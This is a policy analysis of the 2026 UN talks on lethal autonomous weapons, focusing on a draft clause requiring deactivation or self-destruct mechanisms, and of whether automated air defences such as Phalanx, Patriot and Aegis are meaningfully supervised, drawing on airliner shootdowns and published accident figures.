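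There is a good argument for the "or", because a jammer can block an order to stop, and then only something inside the munition can end its mission. Requiring that a person be able to switch off every munition would also rule out weapons for places where radio links don't work, and some states would never agree to that. But the same argument supports "and" for a weapon that has a link, because a person can use the link to correct a mistake, and the mechanism inside the munition limits the danger if the link fails.

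The draft doesn't define its three mechanisms. If states borrowed the definitions from the mines protocol, "self-deactivation" could include a battery running flat. Many small attack drones run on batteries, and one whose detonator needs the same battery would arguably meet the measure by running out of power, even if its designers added nothing.

#### What "timely" permits

The draft doesn't say how soon a deactivation must happen to be "timely". It could mean soon enough to save the first wrong target, soon enough to save the next one, or just before the mission ends. If a supervisor takes 18 seconds to shut down a malfunctioning air defence battery, an official or a manufacturer could call that timely because it prevents further launches, even though it is too late to stop the missiles already fired.

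Grammatically, "timely" applies only to deactivation, and the mechanisms have no time limit. A loitering munition that could attack at any point for nine hours before destroying itself would meet the measure. A mechanism that works after a failed search also does not protect people near a wrong target that the munition has found.

Other measures in the draft make up for some of this. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A nine-hour search over a busy road might fail that test whatever its timer setting. But these provisions govern decisions made before launch and don't give anyone a way to correct a mistake afterwards.

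#### Switching off the launcher

The draft calls for deactivating the weapon *system*, which need not include a munition that has left it. The definition covers a "combination" of weapons and other parts, so a stricter reading is possible, in which the system isn't fully deactivated while one of its missiles is still flying. Nothing in the draft requires that reading, and a state that sells air defences is unlikely to adopt it.

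The difference grows with flight time, as it did with rounds from a gun. Suppose a program launches one attack drone a minute, each drone flies for 30 minutes, and none accepts orders after launch. Even if an operator deactivates the program the instant something goes wrong, the 30 drones already in the air will still attack.

States could fix this by adding a sentence that requires designers to specify what happens to munitions already in flight and, above a certain flight time, to provide a way to stop them. They could also set a maximum failure rate, as the mines protocol does. Numbers are harder to agree on for drones than for mines because a drone's mission may last ten minutes or nine hours. A rule could avoid this problem by counting from the end of the planned mission. For example, it could allow no more than one munition in 1,000 to remain able to attack ten minutes after that point.

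### From the March session to the final report

In March 2026 the experts spent a week on the December draft. The number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text rose during the week from just over 40 to more than 70, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, published by a peace organisation that monitors the talks. The main dispute was about control in general, and the clause on deactivation drew much less attention. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

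The American phrase would greatly change a rule about stopping weapons, because a commander can act in good faith and with care when launching a missile that nobody can recall. The word "control" at least raises the question of what the commander can do after launch. Many delegations objected that the American phrase would not protect civilians.

The Red Cross told the March meeting that the text should go beyond repeating existing law by clarifying how that law applies to autonomous weapons and adding measures for the particular problems they raise. In 2021 it had already recommended that states require human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". This wording calls for both powers and doesn't offer a self-destruct mechanism as a substitute for either.

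By the September session, the Chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but said it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Without "human" before "control", a government could more easily argue that an automatic cut-off is itself a form of control. In the same statement, Human Rights Watch recommended keeping "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, so the measure was still in the Chair's proposals at that point.

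On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair circulated another draft and explained his changes (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He had deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons because delegations could not agree on "shall" or "should". In the list of control measures, he had split one item in two and made mostly stylistic changes. He didn't mention any change to deactivation.

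The American delegation had already complained that week that several paragraphs misstated the law. According to a United Nations transcript, it objected, for instance, to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but did not want a new prohibition. Russia objected to a provision that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, saying that nobody had defined these terms. Pakistan replied that people cannot judge what a weapon will do unless its behaviour is predictable, and cannot properly investigate an attack unless they can trace how it happened.

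Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, wanted to keep all four terms. Its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the text as a usable starting point for rules on meaningful human control, but with serious gaps. The campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts had not included. A reliable off switch would not satisfy that demand, because the campaign objects to any use of such weapons against people.

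#### Türkiye's reservation

On the last day, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said the word "must" in the text could only reflect duties that each state already had, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also did not accept that these passages reflected settled customary law.

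The December draft did not require constant direct control. A weapon with a timer and no radio link could satisfy its deactivation measure, and so could an air defence battery with an off switch. Türkiye's statement matters more for later disputes, because if a court or another government argued that the agreed text required a weapon to remain stoppable throughout its flight, Türkiye could cite the statement and say it had never agreed to that.

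The Chair also recorded an understanding that giving a weapon a category of targets to choose from does not exclude it from the text's definition. The understanding treats a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, differently. This distinction resembles the one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the American directive. It seems to mean that a missile sent against a known flotilla could fall outside the definition, and therefore outside the deactivation measure, even if nobody can recall it.

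#### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to the Chair's statement to the following week's preparatory meeting, reported in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dated the agreement to Saturday. Both dates may be right, because the delegates had "stopped the clock" on Friday evening, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run late and still count as the same day.

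Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a German news report, lists traceability, predictability and reliability among the missing safeguards. Neither account mentions deactivation, so the draft probably kept that measure in some form, though it is less certain that it kept the wording "and/or".

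Losing predictability weakens the remaining measures. If a weapon can disarm itself but nobody can call it back, its users depend on knowing in advance what it will do until it disarms.

Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting but repeated that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods of human control to use. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. On that view, a state could treat the decision to launch as sufficient control for one weapon and require the ability to abort for another, and no other government would have grounds to object. Austria warned that many different national interpretations would undermine the law.

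### The November conference

The experts could only make recommendations, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with their work. The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. The conference decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block the proposal.

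The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Anews reports that the group of experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The United States had wanted five years, according to the German report.

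The conference president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which gives the agreed word as "develop". Under the old mandate, recorded by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". They now have to produce the instrument itself. That is some progress, but a government that dislikes the result can still block it or insist that it be voluntary.

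Support for binding rules looks larger or smaller depending on what one counts:

- More than 70 states had offered to negotiate on the experts' text, and 130 had at some point supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots.
- About 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time at the conference, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.
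- In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". The group had argued in its briefing that one year of real negotiations would be enough.

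The conference was also supposed to review how states were applying the convention's existing protocols, including the one on mines. According to the German report, Russia used the consensus rule to block the review. Governments therefore lost a chance to examine how the only CCW rules that set percentages for self-destruction had worked in practice, just before the experts start work on an instrument that may need similar rules.

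States that don't want to wait until 2028 can use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority agree (65 or more, by Stop Killer Robots' count), the UN has to convene a conference to negotiate it. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and its strongest opponents include several countries that make these weapons.

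## Are automated air defences already safely overseen?

Most air defence batteries could easily meet the deactivation measure in the United Nations draft, because their crews can switch them off. Many people would think this reasonable because they believe that soldiers and sailors have supervised automated air defences safely for decades, and that the real danger lies in weapons that do not exist yet.

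The parts of this argument come from different sources. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences, but didn't say these weapons had a safe record. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group) calls autonomy in lethal systems a "half-century-old reality". *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which disputes the argument, quotes two sources for the claim that a supervisor can override the system. SIPRI's 2017 survey said the operator "can always abort the attack if necessary". Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. A defender of these systems could add that few accidents are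 publicly known for so many weapons over so many years.

Operators may have too little time to decide whether to override an automated air defence. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy essay from ARI, says that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot keep "supervisory windows in the low single-digit seconds", but gives no source for this figure. It also argues, based on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. By that standard, a two-second window is too short for judgement and a four-second one is barely enough. ARI mentions these windows to show that its proposed five-second minimum would not be entirely new, not to defend current oversight.

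The claim that air defences are "safely overseen" can mean three things:

- Someone is watching the system.
- Someone could stop it in time to prevent a mistake.
- It is safe enough even if nobody stops it.

A duty roster can show that someone is watching an automated air defence system, but that person's ability to prevent a mistake depends on the timing and on what the display shows. To judge whether the system is safe enough without intervention, we would need to know how often it makes mistakes in the conditions where crews use it.

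### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are short-range defences like Phalanx, eleven protect a wider area, as Patriot does, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The catalogue covers systems from the 1970s onward and the main countries developing autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts deliberately included the types of system that had shot down three airliners, as well as Phalanx and Iron Dome, because others had called those two unproblematic. The catalogue is not a random sample, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often air defences go wrong.

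For each system, they recorded its users, history, range, targets and upgrades, along with public information about its automatic functions. They aimed to describe the systems and did not score them for autonomy. Where they could find the data, they added two rough indicators of how much the system leaves to a person: how long it takes in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to engaging it, and how many targets it can handle at once.

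Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing. A supervisor who first learns of the target when the system detects it has at most that long to prevent the shot. The S-400, a Russian long-range system, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. If it engaged 36 targets in that time, the supervisor would have about a quarter of a second to consider each one. The supervisor could still switch off the whole system, but could not judge each engagement separately.

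Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have left the operators of many systems with a monitoring job that is both minimal and impossibly complex, the same job Hawley criticised in Patriot. They call this control "meaningless" and argue that governments have come to accept it through practice, without open debate.

The catalogue supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. It shows that many systems can act before a person has time to think about a target. But an upgrade can also help the operator. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says the system's infrared camera lets an operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which radar cannot show.

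Bode and Watts acknowledge weaknesses in their sources. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a system can do, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. The rules on when crews may fire are often secret, and a system may have an automatic mode that its crew does not use. The catalogue therefore contains more information about what the systems can do than about how people operate them.

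The claim that governments have quietly accepted a smaller human role is hard to test, but one of the study's examples supports it. In 2014 the British government told the House of Lords that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. In automatic mode, this is true only if switching that mode on counts as authorising every shot the gun then fires.

### Three airliners

Bode and Watts studied accidents to find out what operators do. Their cases include the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and three losses of airliners. These cases can show how supervision fails but not how often, because Bode and Watts chose cases where something had gone wrong. Automation also played a different part in each airliner case.

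#### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. American captains in the Gulf had more freedom to open fire after the attack on USS Stark the year before. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings and got no reply, probably because the pilot was not monitoring those channels. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

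The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Automation may have contributed to this error. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label that identified it on the crew's displays, and given the old number to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

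The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data through a link with Vincennes. The frigate's captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment Vincennes launched its missiles.

The crew of the Vincennes were watching and had four minutes to decide not to shoot, a long time compared with the windows ARI describes, but they still destroyed an airliner. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. Bode and Watts reply that operators under fire had to make sense of a very complex system, which seems fair with regard to the track number. Because a human decided to fire, the case is weak evidence against automatic firing and much better evidence that having a person approve each shot does not make a system safe.

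#### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Soviet-designed Buk air defence system destroyed Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. International investigators concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. Russia denies involvement.

A Buk battery normally includes a radar vehicle and a command vehicle as well as its launchers, but this launcher was apparently working alone. One expert whom Bode and Watts quote says such a crew would know little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Other experts think the crew probably took the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

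The launcher's mode is unclear, so the study cannot establish whether a person approved this shot. Either way, the crew had almost no means of checking the target. Sending the launcher out without its supporting vehicles may have been the decision that most affected how well anyone could supervise it.

#### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at an airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were waiting for retaliation. An Iranian general said that the battery had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and that its operator had mistaken the airliner for one. The operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

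This account suggests that a person fired, although Iran had reasons to blame an operator rather than its air defences as a whole. Bode and Watts also think that manual mode is more likely. They argue that an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. But they also cite a description of the Tor's automatic mode in which it targets every object it does not recognise as friendly. If that description is right, the airliner could have been in danger even if the software did not classify it as a missile.

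If Bode and Watts are right about the software, the system in automatic mode might not have fired on an airliner that a frightened operator shot down. This is a fair argument for automation, but it depends on how well the software classifies aircraft and does not support the claim that a supervisor makes the system safe.

### What the accident record can prove

There seem to be few known accidents involving automatic fire. To judge how safe it has been, we would also need to know how many chances there were for an accident, and armed forces rarely publish the information needed to work that out.

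Patriot's record in 2003 is a partial exception, because the number of engagements is public. Two of its eleven targets were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the US Army called "unacceptable". Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,500. The first rate is useful to a crew deciding whether to trust the system's shots, and the second to a pilot who wants to know the risk to each flight. Many of those flights probably went nowhere near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500.

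Even the 18% is very uncertain. If the eleven engagements were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not fully independent, because the batteries shared the same software and sometimes each other's mistakes. The figures also don't separate automatic shots from those that a person approved.

Years in service are an even worse measure of experience. Bode and Watts report that the manufacturer had built more than 850 Phalanx guns by 2017. Suppose that 850 guns each serve for 20 years, and that each spends one hour a year in automatic mode with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby:

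**850 guns × 20 years × 1 hour a year = 17,000 hours**

This is less than two years of continuous operation by a single gun. The hour a year is an invented figure, and the real one could be much higher or lower. Without the real figure, nobody can tell whether decades with few accidents mean that the automatic mode is safe or that crews hardly ever use it near other aircraft.

Information about near misses would help, because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. But the public seldom hears about them. The Navy's account of how Gettysburg almost fired at a third jet came out only because the ship had already shot one down. Bode and Watts found only anecdotal reports of near misses involving Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War.

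Secrecy can also hide successes. When a supervisor stops a wrong shot, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry. Alpha Battery's decision not to fire at Nathan White's wingman is public mainly because a reporter pursued the story. Supervisors may therefore prevent many more mistakes than people outside the armed forces know about, and a defender of supervision can reasonably say that the accident record understates its value. That is a reason to publish the missing figures, but it isn't evidence that supervision works until they are published.

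Even when official counts exist, they need to be read with care. The United States claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the true rate below 9%. Bode and Watts attribute part of the difference to officials counting an interception whenever a Patriot exploded close to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. A count of near misses would depend on similar choices about what to include.

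A good record for older air defences would also be weak evidence that newer weapons are safe. ARI points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace the cause of a mistake. Machine-learning systems may fail unpredictably when they encounter something unlike their training data. A government that cites decades of experience with Phalanx to defend a weapon with learned target recognition is therefore relying on evidence about a different technology.

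### Limits that people set beforehand

A stronger argument than the accident record is that people exercise most of their control over air defences in advance, when they decide what the system may fire at, where, and for how long. Defenders of these systems can make this argument and still concede that a supervisor will rarely correct a mistake in the last few seconds.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, describe the difficulty that these limits address. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of the attack, because something in the surroundings triggers it. The study recommends combining three kinds of control:

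- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, its task, and the area and time in which it operates, along with deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms
- control of the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them away while it is active
- supervision, with the ability to intervene when necessary

Most of the limits on the weapon, and all control of its surroundings, work without anyone having to react quickly. But Boulanin and colleagues recommend these measures in addition to supervision, not as a replacement for it.

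#### Why a ship at sea is the easy case

A rough formula shows how limits can protect people even if the supervisor never intervenes:

**expected mistakes = aircraft entering the zone per hour × hours in automatic mode × chance that the system mistakes one for a target**

"Aircraft" here means only those the system should not attack. With invented numbers, a naval gun and a battery on land might compare like this:

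| | Gun on a ship | Battery on land |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or civilian aircraft entering the zone | 1 a day | 40 an hour |
| Time in automatic mode | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Chance of mistaking one for a target | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected mistakes | 0.00007 | 0.96 |

The land battery's software is ten times better at recognising aircraft than the ship's gun's software, but the battery can expect nearly 14,000 times as many mistakes. In this example, the short time and empty sky make the ship's gun safer, and a good supervisor would add little safety during the engagement.

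Real ships have some of these advantages. Few harmless objects fly low and very fast straight at a warship, and a crew can leave the gun in manual until an attack seems likely. Bode and Watts would still call human-machine interaction the decisive part of control. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output and abort. This seems too demanding for Phalanx if the operator has to do it all during an engagement. A crew can learn the gun's weaknesses and check for friendly aircraft before switching to automatic, but has no time to deliberate when a missile is five seconds away.

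Even at sea, the formula can be misleading. A crew that switches to automatic mode only in an emergency may be using it when the surroundings are most confusing, as the crew of USS Jarrett did.

#### Mixed air traffic and wide areas

Vincennes was also a ship at sea, but it was operating close to an airport. The long-range Aegis radar gives a crew more time to judge what is approaching, but the Pentagon's investigators noted that its range was of little use against an aircraft that had just taken off nearby. The traffic within a weapon's reach matters more than whether the weapon is on land or at sea.

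Long range makes that traffic harder to control. A system with ten times the range covers a hundred times the area, which usually contains far more aircraft. Crews may also have to keep a long-range system ready for weeks, whereas they may need a ship's gun in automatic mode for only a few minutes.

Closing the airspace would have protected two of the three airliners without anyone having to recognise them on a screen. In the four weeks before the loss of Flight 17, Ukraine lost more than ten military aircraft to fire over the region, yet its authorities kept the airspace open to airliners. Iran let airliners fly from Tehran while its air defences were on their highest alert. Iran's government had authority over both the missiles and the airspace. In eastern Ukraine, only the Ukrainian authorities could close the airspace, and they did not control the launcher. Control of the surroundings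 works only if the people responsible for the weapon can keep others away, or at least warn them.

A limit on types of target has a different weakness, because it depends on the system recognising the type correctly. ARI would exempt defences against incoming munitions from its five-second minimum, since the projectile is already in flight and its flight time limits how long there is to respond. That makes sense when the target is a projectile, but the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an incoming missile, and the Tor operator reportedly made the same mistake with the Ukrainian airliner. Either mistake would have made the engagement look exempt.

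#### People as targets

Limits on targets work best when the system can measure something that reliably separates a proper target from everything else. Speed and course do this fairly well for missiles near a ship. No such measurement separates a fighter from a civilian, who may be the same height, move at the same speed and even carry a rifle. A fighter who surrenders gains legal protection at once, but the software may not recognise the gesture of surrender. Limits on time and area can reduce the number of people at risk, but they don't identify which of those people the system may attack.

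Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns may require further restrictions on weapons that target people. The Stop Killer Robots statement of 2020 gave the fact that air defences target munitions as one reason to regard them as acceptable. But some air defences can attack other targets too. Patriot and Aegis can both attack aircraft with people inside. According to Bode and Watts, Russia's arms exporter advertises the AK-630M-2, a naval gun that defends against missiles, as also able to fire at enemy troops on shore. Even a perfect record against missiles would not be evidence that such a gun could safely choose its own targets on shore.
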